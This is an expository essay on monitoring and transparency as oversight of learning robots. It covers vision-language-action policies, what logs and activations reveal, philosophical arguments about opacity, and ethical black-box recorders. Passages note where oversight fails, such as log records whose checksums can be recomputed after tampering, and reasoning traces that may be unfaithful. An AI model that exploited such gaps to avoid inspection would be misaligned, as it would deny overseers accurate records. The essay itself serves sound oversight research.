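# Monitoring and transparency as oversight of learning robots: what people can inspect of a robot's data and decision logic

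## What a learning robot is and what can be looked at inside it

A learning robot is a machine that has learned from data how to act in the physical world. Its engineers collect examples or let the robot practise, and a training procedure turns that experience into software, so nobody writes down how to grasp a cup or when to brake for a cyclist. Warehouse arms, household humanoids and self-driving cars can all be learning robots. To oversee one, people must be able to find out what it did and why, and then correct it or hold someone to account. Monitoring and transparency are one family of proposals for making this possible. People record what the robot sensed, computed and did, and open those records and the software to examination.

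The *learned policy* is the trained part of a robot's software, which turns sensor readings into movements. In current research it is often a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, reviewed 89 works and found that most recent models have three to seven billion *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the network behaves. A newer group has fewer than a billion. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, built a robot policy on a much larger vision-and-language network, with 552 billion weights.

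### From camera image to motor command

Suppose someone tells a robot arm on a kitchen counter to put a cup on a shelf. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an openly released model with seven billion weights in enough detail to follow one decision from start to finish.

A camera takes a picture of the counter, 224 by 224 pixels. Two vision networks convert patches of the picture into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network translates those lists into the format a language model uses for words. The language model then receives the picture and the instruction as a single sequence and predicts what comes next, much as it would continue a sentence. Its developers had replaced the 256 least used entries in its vocabulary with movement codes, so it predicts a string of seven of these codes. For a typical arm, they represent three changes of position, three changes of orientation and one value that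 opens or closes the gripper, as *ExpReS-VLA* (2025) describes for a similar model.

Each code stands for one of 256 equal steps between the 1st and the 99th percentile of the movements in the training data. If that range for vertical movement were 2 cm down to 2 cm up (invented figures), one step would span about 0.16 mm, and code 192 would raise the gripper by roughly a centimetre. The arm moves, the camera supplies a new picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on a single consumer graphics card. A ten-second reach for the cup therefore takes about 60 decisions and 420 numbers, and no step in the cycle requires the program to output a statement that the object is a cup or that the shelf is clear.

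Newer models usually plan several movements at once. In the notation of Kadam and Parsa, the policy is a probability distribution $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. The observation $o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$ combines the images, the instruction and the robot's own joint and gripper state, and $A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$ is a "chunk" of $H$ future actions. In one set of simulated tasks, the policy of Yu and colleagues produced sixteen movements from each observation and carried out eight before computing new ones. The eighth movement was therefore based on a picture taken seven movements earlier. An investigator reading a *log*, a time-stamped record of what a robot sensed, computed or did, can misinterpret a command by pairing it with the newest picture instead of the one the policy used.

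### Rules that people can read, and weights

The same arm could instead follow a hand-written rule that stops it if the gripper force exceeds X. Anyone who can read the rule knows before the arm moves what it will do at any force. The owner of thin porcelain can ask for a smaller X. After a breakage, an engineer can use the force reading to check whether the rule was badly chosen or the arm failed to follow it.

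Early planning robots kept much more than their safety rules in this form. Shakey, a wheeled robot developed by the research institute SRI between 1966 and 1972, held its model of the world as logical statements. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes how an experimenter could type the command FETCH to list, for example, every object in a given room. A planner called STRIPS used the same statements to work out sequences of actions. Shakey's reflexes were just as easy to read. It would not move while one of its touch sensors was touching an obstacle unless someone had overridden that reflex, and the world model contained an entry for the override.

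Shakey's legibility depended on a very simple world of uniformly painted blocks, lit so that there were almost no shadows. Vallor and Bekey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, give the usual reason for moving beyond written rules. A programmer can write a rule that switches on a car's turn signal 75 metres before a turn, but situations on real roads are often too numerous, ambiguous or unpredictable for such rules to handle without machine learning.

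A learned policy contains no written rule about how much force to use. OpenVLA's training made 27 passes through 970,000 recorded demonstrations of robot arms at work, adjusting the network's weights so that the movement codes it predicted came closer to the recorded ones. If the arm now grips cups gently, it presumably does so because the arms in the demonstrations did. That regularity may be real, but no one can look it up in the weights or read from them whether it extends to a cup unlike any in the data. People can test the arm on more cups, but the results show only how it handles those cups.

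The numbers inside the network come in two kinds, and overseers can learn different things from each. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, write one common type of layer as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i [f_\theta(x)]_i \, w_\theta^{(i)}$$

where $x$ is what the layer receives. The vectors $w_\theta^{(i)}$ are made of weights, and they stay the same whatever the camera picks up. The multipliers $[f_\theta(x)]_i$ are *activations*, numbers the network computes internally while handling one particular input, and they change with every picture. The weights therefore belong to everything the arm might ever do, and the activations to this cup at this moment. Neither comes with labels. Häon and colleagues judge that methods for interpreting VLAs fall far short of classical robotics, where engineers start from explicit models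 of how the arm moves. Philosophers have their own arguments about how deep this *opacity* goes, meaning the condition in which an overseer cannot tell why a machine produced a given output, even with its records in hand.

Some learning robots still run on control logic that people can read. *Weights or Skills?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) divides current robot learning between policies stored in weights and systems that write executable programs for the robot, which people can inspect. A program for shelving the cup might well contain a readable force limit. But a language model usually writes the program, so the overseer can read the rule and still not know why the model generated that rule rather than another.

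### What there is to inspect

The cup example yields seven things that an overseer might examine.

| Item | In the cup example | Question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Recorded demonstrations of arms handling objects | Did the policy train on cups, shelves and lighting like these? |
| Software version | The exact weights and surrounding code on the arm that day | Was this the same policy that passed its tests? |
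| Sensor input | Camera images, joint positions and the instruction | What information did the policy have, and was the cup in view? |
| Activations | Numbers inside the network for one picture | Did the network carry information about the cup or the state of the gripper? |
| Reasoning trace | Text the model writes before acting, describing the scene and its plan | What plan did the model put into words? |
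| Command | The seven numbers for the motors | What movement did the software request? |
| Outcome | The cup's final position, the arm's measured path, the gripper force | What happened, and did the arm carry out the command? |

Suppose the cup ends up on the floor. If the picture shows the cup clearly but the command sent the gripper ten centimetres to its left, the fault is probably in the policy. If the command was right but the arm missed, the engineer should check the motors. An engineer can often trace a failure to one stage from the sensor input, command and outcome, which take relatively little storage. But these records alone don't show why the policy, which was learned rather than written by an engineer, turned that picture into that command.

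To explain why a robot arm acted as it did, an overseer can examine its training data, activations and reasoning trace, but each has gaps. *OpenVLA* criticizes developers of closed models for offering only limited visibility into their design and data. OpenVLA's own developers released its weights, code and robot demonstrations, but the model is built on vision and language components whose makers did not disclose what they trained on. Kadam and Parsa found that a large share of papers on VLAs report training data in incompatible units or do not quantify them at all. An outsider may therefore be unable to find out whether the arm had ever trained on a glass cup.

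Activations take up a lot of storage. In a simulated kitchen, the large network of Yu and colleagues passed 568 items of 5,120 numbers each to the part that generates movements. That is nearly three million numbers for a single chunk, at only one point in the network. An engineer need not store them all, because someone who has kept the exact weights and the exact input can in principle run the network again and recompute them. Yu and colleagues' policy also starts each chunk from random noise, so a faithful replay of the movement needs that noise as well. According to Kadam and Parsa, most VLAs use only the current observation, but some also use stored keyframes or earlier video. For those, the last picture before the fall is only part of the input needed for a replay.

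Robots produce reasoning traces only if their developers design them to. Kadam and Parsa describe models that write out plans, subtasks and object positions before each action, and a navigation model that writes its reasoning only when needed. Yu and colleagues left out text altogether, arguing that repeated reasoning makes each decision slow and computationally demanding. Even when a trace exists, its *faithfulness*, the degree to which it reflects the process that produced the action, remains uncertain.

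### Learning before deployment and learning in use

Inspection is simplest when the robot stops learning before it goes to work. Its weights then don't change until someone installs an update, all arms with the same version have the same policy, and a test on one is evidence about the others. Learning during use removes these advantages, and it can do so in several ways.

In *π∗0.6*, the company Physical Intelligence (2025) deployed a VLA, collected the robot's own attempts together with corrections from people, and trained the model further on both. The company has an incentive to do this because, by Kadam and Parsa's account, the method more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved failures on the hardest of its tasks. People can keep track of these changes if each round of training produces a numbered version and someone examines it before release. Continuous adaptation is harder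 to follow. *ExpReS-VLA* treats the robot as adapting through one interaction after another, so the weights in its equations carry a time index, $\theta_t$. "The policy" then refers to a series of policies, and an inspection report describes only one of them.

A robot's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. In *VLRLA* (2026), the robot stores past interactions and the rewards that followed, and its policy computes new actions partly from that memory. Jena and colleagues describe systems that store programs they have written and retrieve them for later tasks. The kitchen arm might pass an inspection on Monday, drop a cup on Tuesday and approach the shelf differently from then on. An inspector who compared Monday's weights with Wednesday's would find them identical and could wrongly conclude that the arm had not changed. The version record for such robots therefore has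 to include a dated record of the memory as well.

Vallor and Bekey also worry that refining a robot "in the wild", meaning in uncontrolled real-world conditions, involves bystanders in its training without their consent. This worry is relevant to records too, because the people nearest to a change in the robot's behaviour may not know it happened.

### Who inspects, and what has to be true for it to help

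An *overseer* is anyone who inspects a robot in order to correct it or hold someone to account. Vallor and Bekey argue that a supervisor cannot reliably assess a robot's decision without being able to query the robot about its evidence and chain of reasoning, and that a human cannot properly supervise a "mute 'black box'". This seems too strong as a general requirement, because different overseers have different jobs.

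The operator stands in the kitchen with a hand near the stop button. They need to know what the arm is about to do and whether something is wrong, but can manage without knowing how the network works. Vallor and Bekey mention reporting a confidence value with each choice, which would suit an operator well, provided the value tracks actual reliability. A remote supervisor has a similar task but depends on the information sent over the connection. In *remote assistance*, for example, staff respond to an autonomous vehicle's requests or give it guidance, and they need a current view of the scene and the reason for the request.

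The manufacturer's engineer has to reproduce the failure and prevent the next one, so everything in the table is useful, including activations. An accident investigator wants much of the same material but comes from outside and arrives late, and so needs unaltered logs with synchronized clocks and proof of which version was running. A data recorder serves this purpose by keeping logs securely for later investigation. A regulator wants to know whether a whole class of arms drops or crushes things too often, and rarely needs the details of one dropped cup. Comparable records from many machines are therefore more useful to the regulator than detailed records from one, and access to them depends largely on what the law requires companies to keep and hand over.

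A record helps any of these people oversee a robot only if it exists, they can get it, they can understand it, and it arrives in time for them to act. Even then it may not be enough, because an operator who understands everything still needs a working stop button. Any one of these conditions can fail while others hold. If a model doesn't write out its reasoning, there is no reasoning trace to read. A closed model's training data exist, but the investigator can't get them. Anyone can download OpenVLA's weights, but the file contains seven billion unlabelled numbers, which a person can't understand by reading them.

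Whether a record comes in time depends on who needs it and for what. Vallor and Bekey contrast a doctor, who can take time to evaluate a computer's treatment recommendation, with the supervisor of a self-driving car, whose job may be virtually impossible to do in real time at the speed required. Slower robots fall between these cases. When Yu and colleagues had a two-armed robot plug in a phone charger, their policy took a median of 384 milliseconds to return each chunk of movements, and successful trials under familiar conditions lasted a median of 114 seconds. No person could review each chunk at that pace, but someone could easily watch the robot for two minutes and stop it on seeing the plug go astray. With the cup, though, the first visible sign of trouble may be the fall. An investigator needs the log to survive until the inquiry opens, and has to report the findings before other arms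 with the same policy repeat the mistake.

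## Arguments about why a machine's processing is opaque to its operators

Writers on opacity disagree about where it lies. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that the word can refer to a property of the AI system or to the situation of the person trying to understand it. The difference matters to an overseer of the kitchen arm because access, training or more time can improve the overseer's situation, but opacity in the learned policy itself requires building the arm differently.

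### Wiener: understanding that comes too late

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) attributed the difficulty to time. He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that they can therefore always step in and change what it does. His counterexample was a kind of checkers program that scores possible moves by weighting factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move. From time to time, it stops playing, reviews the record of past games and works out which weighting would have fitted the won games best. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could clearly beat the person who had written it.

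His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To prevent a harmful action, people must understand what the machine is doing before the action is complete.
2. When a machine works out its own strategy, its designer and operator lose their grasp of many of the steps by which it reaches a conclusion.
3. They may recover that understanding through study, but nothing guarantees that they will do so faster than the machine acts.
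4. Human criticism of the machine may therefore come too late to have any effect.

In the third premise, Wiener accepted that people may, in principle, eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. He denied only that they would understand it in time. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be healthy but who cannot stand up because the body sends no information about its position. Similarly, an operator with a working stop button may not know when to press it.

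This can happen with slow machines too. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The owner of a kitchen arm that grips slightly too hard, weakening the cups' handles a little every day, would likewise learn of the problem too late.

Unreadable weights are secondary to this argument, since a hand-written program can also work faster than its operator can follow. But people can think through written rules beforehand. An engineer, for example, can set a force limit that a robot arm then applies faster than anyone could react. Wiener gave similar advice, writing that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be quite sure of the purpose they put into it. This remedy depends on being able to examine the machine's behaviour in advance.

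### Matthias: weights in place of rules

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, argued that this advance examination fails with learning machines. He traced a gradual loss of control through the history of programming. In a conventional program, a person writes every statement, so anyone competent can inspect the code, find an error and fix it. Programmers have less control over expert systems, which draw conclusions from a store of written facts and rules, because they no longer decide the order in which the program applies the rules. People can still read and correct the rules themselves.

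A neural network contains no such list. Matthias considers it even more important that its trainers cannot see what information it lacks. The kitchen arm's network, for example, might lack the information that thin glass needs a lighter grip than china. If the network keeps learning while in use, it learns by trial and error, so its makers have to allow it some mistakes.

Matthias used these observations as premises in an argument about blame:

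1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A learning machine acts on weights that nobody wrote and nobody can interpret directly, and it may go on changing them in use.
3. Neither its maker nor its operator can therefore predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. So for some actions of learning machines, nobody can justly be held responsible.

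In one of his examples, he imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its own walking style and finds that galloping saves battery power. It gallops through the apartment, runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy.

The argument depends heavily on what "predict" means in its third step. If a robot's weights are fixed, an engineer with everything needed for a replay can also compute the next command before the robot carries it out. But the engineer has no general rule that covers pictures nobody has thought of trying. This gap is serious, but it does not obviously excuse the manufacturer, who could know that galloping robots sometimes hit children without knowing which child or when. Matthias himself grants in a footnote that the maker of a self-adjusting elevator might be responsible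 for selling it without proper warning of the dangers. The premise that nobody can look inside a network is also weaker than it was in 2004, since researchers now try to read particular facts from activations.

### Kinds of opacity, and what a database does about them

Wiener points to the operator's lack of time, and Matthias to the manufacturer's lack of a readable rule. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three further reasons why someone may fail to understand a learned system. The owner may keep it secret, the person looking at it may lack the skill to read code or data, or the way the machine computes may not match the way people reason. The third reason can be argued from how training works. Training adjusts a huge number of quantities together and keeps whatever combination gives good results, and nothing in this process favours combinations that match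 human concepts. People, however, explain a decision by citing a few reasons, each meaningful on its own. Even a skilled person with full access may therefore find nothing in the machine that would count as a reason.

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that a skilled person with access might still want. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data. Creel was answering philosophers of science who had concluded that some computer models must remain opaque and that scientists should stop insisting on transparency. Her premises are that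 people want transparency for particular purposes, such as finding an error, that each form can exist without the others, and that one form is sometimes enough. It follows that the impossibility of complete transparency is a poor reason to give up on all of it.

Creel also disputes the importance of speed. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had described some computations as opaque partly because they run too fast for people to follow. Creel replies that even a simple sum on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet a programmer can understand it immediately afterwards from the code and the logs. Wiener's problem therefore mainly affects the operator at the counter. An accident investigator has more time, but checking a large program step by step could take longer than a human lifetime. *OpenVLA*'s model needs roughly all of its seven billion weights to produce one movement code. A person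 working day and night, at one multiplication a second, would need about 220 years to check one code.

Suppose the manufacturer of the kitchen arm keeps a searchable database of logs from every arm it has sold, and a cup has just hit the floor.

| Kind of opacity | What the database removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Ignorance of the stored records, for people who have access | Whatever the company withholds or never stored, perhaps the training data |
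| Lack of skill | Some of the labour, if the search tool gives plain labels and replays the video | The owner still needs an engineer to interpret joint angles and error codes |
| Mismatch with human reasoning | Almost nothing | Numbers inside the policy that correspond to no stated reason |
| Functional | Ignorance of broad regularities, such as which cups fall most often | The rule, if there is one, that the policy follows |
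| Structural | Doubt about which version of the code and weights was running | How those weights together produce a grip |
| Run | Most of it, if the logs hold the inputs, version, noise and hardware faults | Anything that happened outside the sensors' range or went unrecorded |

The database is most useful for understanding individual runs, so Winfield and Jirotka's case for fitting robots with recorders is also strongest there. Some faults show up only at that level. Creel gives the example of a telescope carried by a balloon, in which cosmic rays can flip bits and corrupt the data. Studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal the resulting error, because both may be sound. A damaged camera cable on the kitchen arm would be a similar case.

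It is easy to overestimate how much a search reduces functional opacity. If a search showed that glossy cups fall five times as often as matt ones (an invented figure), the company could act the same day, for example by warning its customers, but it still would not know why the policy mishandles glossy cups. Creel discusses a comparable case from political science, the economist Ray Fair's model in which a strong economy predicts that the party in power will win re-election. The correlation is fairly robust, but researchers have declined to call it a satisfying theory until someone explains the process behind it. The glossy cups may fall because reflections hide the rim from the camera, or because the people who recorded the demonstrations used only matt cups. A different lamp might fix the first problem but would not fix the second.

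To tell the two apart, the company would need a record of its training data as well as its logs. Google researchers once had an image-recognition network generate pictures of dumbbells, and many of the dumbbells had an arm attached. The researchers suspected that every dumbbell in the training pictures had someone holding it. Creel classes this as a gain in run transparency because it revealed a feature of the training pictures that nobody had noticed. The generated pictures did not show which part of the network to change, and she notes that the usual repair in such cases is to retrain on better pictures.

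Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, warn that people sometimes assume that if they can see a system, they know how it works and can govern it. A company that has video of every fall and can sort the falls by cup could easily make that mistake.

### Robbins: confine the machine

Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, thinks that people can often live with the opacity that a database leaves. Some opaque programs are valuable because they do not work from reasons a person could state. A program that sorts photographs of moles into malignant and benign may do better than dermatologists for that reason, and requiring human reasons from it could make it worse. Robbins thinks people instead need to know the machine's training data, inputs, function and possible outputs, and the boundaries within which it works. With this knowledge they can judge where it may safely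 operate and keep it there.

Robbins calls this *envelopment*, after the robotics term for the space a robot can reach. He borrows the philosopher Luciano Floridi's example of a dishwasher, a simple machine that succeeds because it works inside a closed box built around its abilities. A humanoid robot washing dishes at the sink would have no such box, and Robbins imagines it scrubbing a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or mistaking a tablet computer for a plate.

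Robbins's examples suggest two ways of making an opaque machine acceptable, which are to limit what it can encounter or to limit what it can do. The owner of a Roomba, a small robot vacuum cleaner, can first clear the floor of anything that might cause trouble, but nobody could survey everything that a guide robot for blind people might meet outdoors. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would produce only legal Go moves even if it received live video from security cameras all over the world. Robbins thinks driverless cars have neither protection, since their inputs are practically unlimited and their outputs can kill. He concludes that it is unethical to use a machine if its envelope is too hard to build.

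A home is more like the road than the dishwasher, because children, pets and visitors come and go and the arm's maker cannot list its inputs. Limits on force and speed reduce the harm from a collision, and a manufacturer can set them without knowing how the policy works. But the harm a movement does often depends on what surrounds it. Tilting an empty cup by 90 degrees is harmless, but tilting a full kettle that far above a toddler is dangerous. To prevent only the dangerous tilt, the arm must recognize the kettle and the toddler, which requires the same kind of opaque network that the safety envelope was supposed to contain.

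Even *OpenVLA*'s developers could not have fully supplied the first item on Robbins's list, because the model's components were built with undisclosed data. A robot's function is just as hard to define. Robbins complains that even "wash dishes" is too vague, since it might include finding the dishes, putting them away and sweeping up broken glass, and a robot that accepts any spoken instruction has no defined function at all. He accepts that his requirements exclude general-purpose machines. A manufacturer that wants to sell one anyway could use its logs to learn what the robots encounter in people's homes, but only after deploying them.

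### Rudin: build models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to developers keeping an opaque model and adding a second program to explain it. She argues that this is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm, and that designers should build models that are interpretable from the start. HealthExec, reporting on an article by Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues, explains that the second program finds a readable function whose outputs closely match those of the opaque model, but the opaque model still makes the decisions.

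LIME, a widely discussed tool of this kind, fits a simple model to a classifier's behavior around a single case and returns a short list of factors, such as sneezing and headache without fatigue for a diagnosis of flu. Creel explains that the diagnostic system actually combined hundreds or thousands of tiny factors rather than drawing up such a list, so LIME's summary would be of little use for finding out what had gone wrong inside it. She still considers the tool worthwhile, because a doctor who saw toe injuries listed as a sign of short-sightedness would know that the system had learned something odd. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding and help doctors and AI systems reach more accurate results together. Rudin's position seems better for accident investigation, because an approximation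 can match the robot's policy on nearly every cup and still be wrong about the one that fell.

A readable model requires readable inputs. A program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may start from facts that already have names, such as the number of prior arrests. *OpenVLA* starts from about 50,000 pixels, in which a cup, a rim or the edge of a shelf must be identified before a rule can mention it. Rudin still includes computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could potentially replace black boxes. But networks became attractive partly because, as Matthias observes, they can learn distinctions for which their trainers cannot write down a procedure. In a home, the rule "stop if a hand is near the blade" is readable, but it is only as reliable as the network that detects hands. Rudin's approach is better suited to limits that a simple sensor can check, such as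 grip force.

### London: tested reliability

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and patients had good reason to take it because it did work. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, similarly argues that tested reliability can matter more than explanation. London describes a full justification of a recommendation as one that connects it to a model of causes in the field and to the field's principles. The most powerful learning techniques often gain their accuracy by giving up access to such knowledge, London notes, so insisting on a justification may mean accepting a less accurate system. Expert judgement is not necessarily a safe alternative, because professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods, as London writes in *Groundhog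 Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*.

How much testing would a kitchen arm need? Let $p$ be the chance that it drops a cup on any one attempt, and suppose it completes $n$ independent attempts without dropping any. The probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably open:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To support a claim that a robot arm drops at most one cup in a million, the manufacturer needs about three million attempts in a row without a failure. At ten seconds each, these would take one arm nearly a year, but a hundred arms could finish them in three and a half days, so the amount of testing is not a great obstacle.

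The formula's assumptions are harder to satisfy. It assumes that the arm stays the same throughout, and that the attempts are a fair sample of those the arm will make in use. Updating the weights undermines the first assumption, so the company has to decide how much of the old evidence still counts. The second is also doubtful, because three million attempts in a test kitchen are weak evidence of how the arm will perform in a home with wet cups, a low winter sun and a cat on the counter. To choose a fair sample, engineers must know which differences between kitchens affect the policy's decisions, and they can't see this in an opaque policy. Some understanding of how the arm decides therefore helps them test it properly, so explanation matters more than the comparison with aspirin suggests.

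There are two further reasons for caution in applying arguments about medical AI to a kitchen robot arm. First, a medical program usually advises a doctor, who can disregard it, while the arm acts by itself. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds the case against black boxes compelling where they operate autonomously, but not for all medical AI that lacks explanations. Second, Matthias denies that statistics can settle who is to blame. He writes that knowing 97% of elevators run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors and does not help to decide who is responsible for one. London and Matthias can both be right, because a failure rate helps a buyer decide whether to let the arm into the house, but after an accident the family will still want to know what happened.

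### Are people any more transparent?

People let cooks handle knives around them although nobody can inspect a cook's brain. John Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether it is a double standard to demand more transparency from machines. The main premise comes from Matthias, who remarks that introductions, examinations and psychological tests all exist because no one can look into another person's head and see the knowledge and intentions there. A speaker quoted by openparliament.ca (2019) concluded from the same comparison that, as code becomes harder to comprehend, it may become more important to look at outcomes as well and to hold systems responsible for them.

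Overseers who accept a person's driving test without a brain scan cannot reject a robot merely because it has unreadable parts, but they can infer less from a short test of a robot than from one of a person. An examiner already knows a great deal about people. Someone who carries a china cup safely will almost certainly take care with a glass one, having grown up in a world where glass breaks. The examiner cannot assume this of a robot. Vallor and Bekey recall that IBM's Watson computer beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but also answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities, a mistake novices would have avoided. Until someone has learned which of a robot's abilities go together, its success at one household task is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

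Vallor and Bekey also ask what justifies letting a human supervisor overrule a machine that has consistently done better than people. One answer is that the machine's record covers only situations it has already faced, and a person who is present may see that the current one is different.

Overseers may also have good reason to ask more of machines than of people, because they can examine machines more closely. An engineer can show a policy the same picture a thousand times, change one cup in it and compare the commands, which no examiner can do with a cook. The stakes are also higher, because a flaw in a learned policy is present in every arm that runs the same version, whereas a careless cook endangers only one kitchen.

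## Recorders and searchable databases that have been built for robots

Engineers can repeatedly test a robot's policy on the same image only if the robot saved that image. Aviation has long met a similar need for saved data by putting recorders on board. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) trace these recorders to 1958, when larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders, and note that those on modern aircraft log more than 1,000 parameters. Road vehicles have event data recorders, for which the engineering association IEEE first published a standard in 2004.

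### The ethical black box

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which continuously records sensor data and relevant internal states. They reasoned that investigators need this record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that nobody can settle who is responsible without knowing this. They also argued that the public is unlikely to trust robots without this transparency.

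In an interview quoted in Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an “Ethical Black Box”*, Winfield said that without an internal log it would be "more or less impossible to tell what happened". This seems exaggerated when a robot drops a cup in the kitchen, since the owner may have watched it fall. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged a mock accident in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, and the volunteer investigators used witness interviews alongside the recorder's data. But witnesses cannot see which command the software sent to the gripper, and investigators often need to know this to tell a bad decision from a weak motor.

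Winfield and colleagues call the recorder "ethical" because they believe deploying social robots without one would be irresponsible. By social robots they mean intelligent service robots designed to interact with people. The word "ethical" can mislead, because the device makes no moral judgements.

Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. This rule conflicts with another proposed use of the recorder, letting the robot answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" To answer from the log, the robot's control system would have to read its own recorder, which would break the rule, as acknowledged in a footnote to the proposal. A separate program that reads a copy of the log might avoid the conflict.

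### The draft standard and a sample log

The 2022 paper contains a draft open standard (version 0.1) for a recorder that is a software module. The standard defines three types of record.

| Record | Number kept | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | Robot's name, manufacturer and a responsible person's contact details. Version, serial number and operator are optional |
| "Data data" | One | Number of stored records, dates and times of the oldest and newest, and the position for the next one |
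| Robot data | As many as fit | Motor commands and measured positions, battery, touch and other sensors, sound, pictures, text commands and replies, decisions with reasons |

All the data is in ASCII, a plain text format, so an investigator can read most fields without the manufacturer's software. Each field starts with a four-character label. For example, *actD* gives the value demanded of a motor, *actV* the value it reached, and *decC* a decision code followed by a reason. Pictures and sounds are also stored as text, in hexadecimal digits, which doubles their size because each byte takes two characters.

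The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera pictures every ten seconds or less often. User commands go into the log when they occur. Here is how the kitchen arm's log might look under these defaults. The values are invented and some fields are left out. Motor 7 is the gripper, and its value is the gap between the fingers in millimetres.

| Time | Fields | Meaning |
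|---|---|---|
| 14:05:01:300 | txtC put the cup on the shelf | The owner's instruction |
| 14:05:04:000 | actD 007:+0060.00, actV 007:+0064.00, tchS 01:212, decC 0007: | Gripper told to close to 60 mm but stopped at 64 by the cup. Decision 7 is "grasp", with no reason given |
| 14:05:05:000 | camF 01:00041200: (picture) | Cup between the fingers |
| 14:05:06:000 | actD 007:+0060.00, actV 007:+0064.00, tchS 01:208 | Cup still held |
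| 14:05:08:000 | actD 007:+0060.00, actV 007:+0060.00, tchS 01:000 | Nothing between the fingers |
| 14:05:15:000 | camF 01:00039800: (picture) | Empty gripper |

The log shows that the command to the gripper never changed, so the software did not trigger the release. The cup slipped out between 14:05:06 and 14:05:08. The arm may have swung too fast in those two seconds, or somebody may have knocked it, but the log has no picture or motor reading from the interval. A policy like *OpenVLA*'s makes 60 decisions in a ten-second reach, and the recorder would capture about five of them, along with one picture. These recording rates suit a slow wheeled robot better than an arm, and a manufacturer could choose faster ones.

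Faster recording fills the store sooner. Once the store is full, the recorder overwrites the robot data records, starting with the oldest. At the default rates, the arm would write 2,160 records an hour, so a store with room for 100,000 (an invented capacity) would fill after about 46 hours of use. An owner who kept using the arm after the accident could therefore erase the evidence without knowing it. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield calls the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and their format, so rules for freezing the store after an accident would have to come later.

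The draft also makes the motor, sensor and decision fields in each robot data record optional, though it requires times and a checksum. This lets one standard fit many robots, but a nearly empty log could comply. The checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the record, would reveal accidental damage. It offers little protection against deliberate changes, because the draft specifies a non-cryptographic method and a person who edits the record could calculate a new one. *AUDITA* (2026) presents its audit record as a successor to the ethical black box for systems with several autonomous agents. It uses ledger technology to work out what caused an accident, and its record is meant to serve both blame-free safety analysis and the allocation of responsibility that insurers and courts need.

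Winfield first tried the recorder on the e-puck, a small two-wheeled research robot. He explains in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) that he wanted a general module for any robot, with two parts that programmers would adapt. One is a list of what to log, which for the e-puck began with two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery level and a decision code. The other is a function that fetches those values from the robot. A decision entry could read "turn left", "40 degrees" and "avoid obstacle right". By 2022, the project had also built and tested a recorder for MiRo, an animal-shaped companion robot. Winfield's announcement gives no results from these tests, so they are evidence that the recorder can be implemented on two small robots, but not yet that it helps people investigate real accidents.

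The e-puck's reason field is easy to fill because its programmer can attach a phrase to the rule that makes the robot turn. A robot with a learned policy has no such rule, so the arm's log above has a blank after decision 7.

### Databases that connect measurements to tasks

In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) argue that a machine's behaviour should be transparent to designers, users and regulators in ways that suit each group's needs. A list of motor positions suits few of these people, so researchers at the University of Bremen have built systems that connect such measurements to descriptions of what the robot was doing. These include KnowRob, a knowledge system for robots, and openEASE, a web service that lets people and robots query recordings made with KnowRob.

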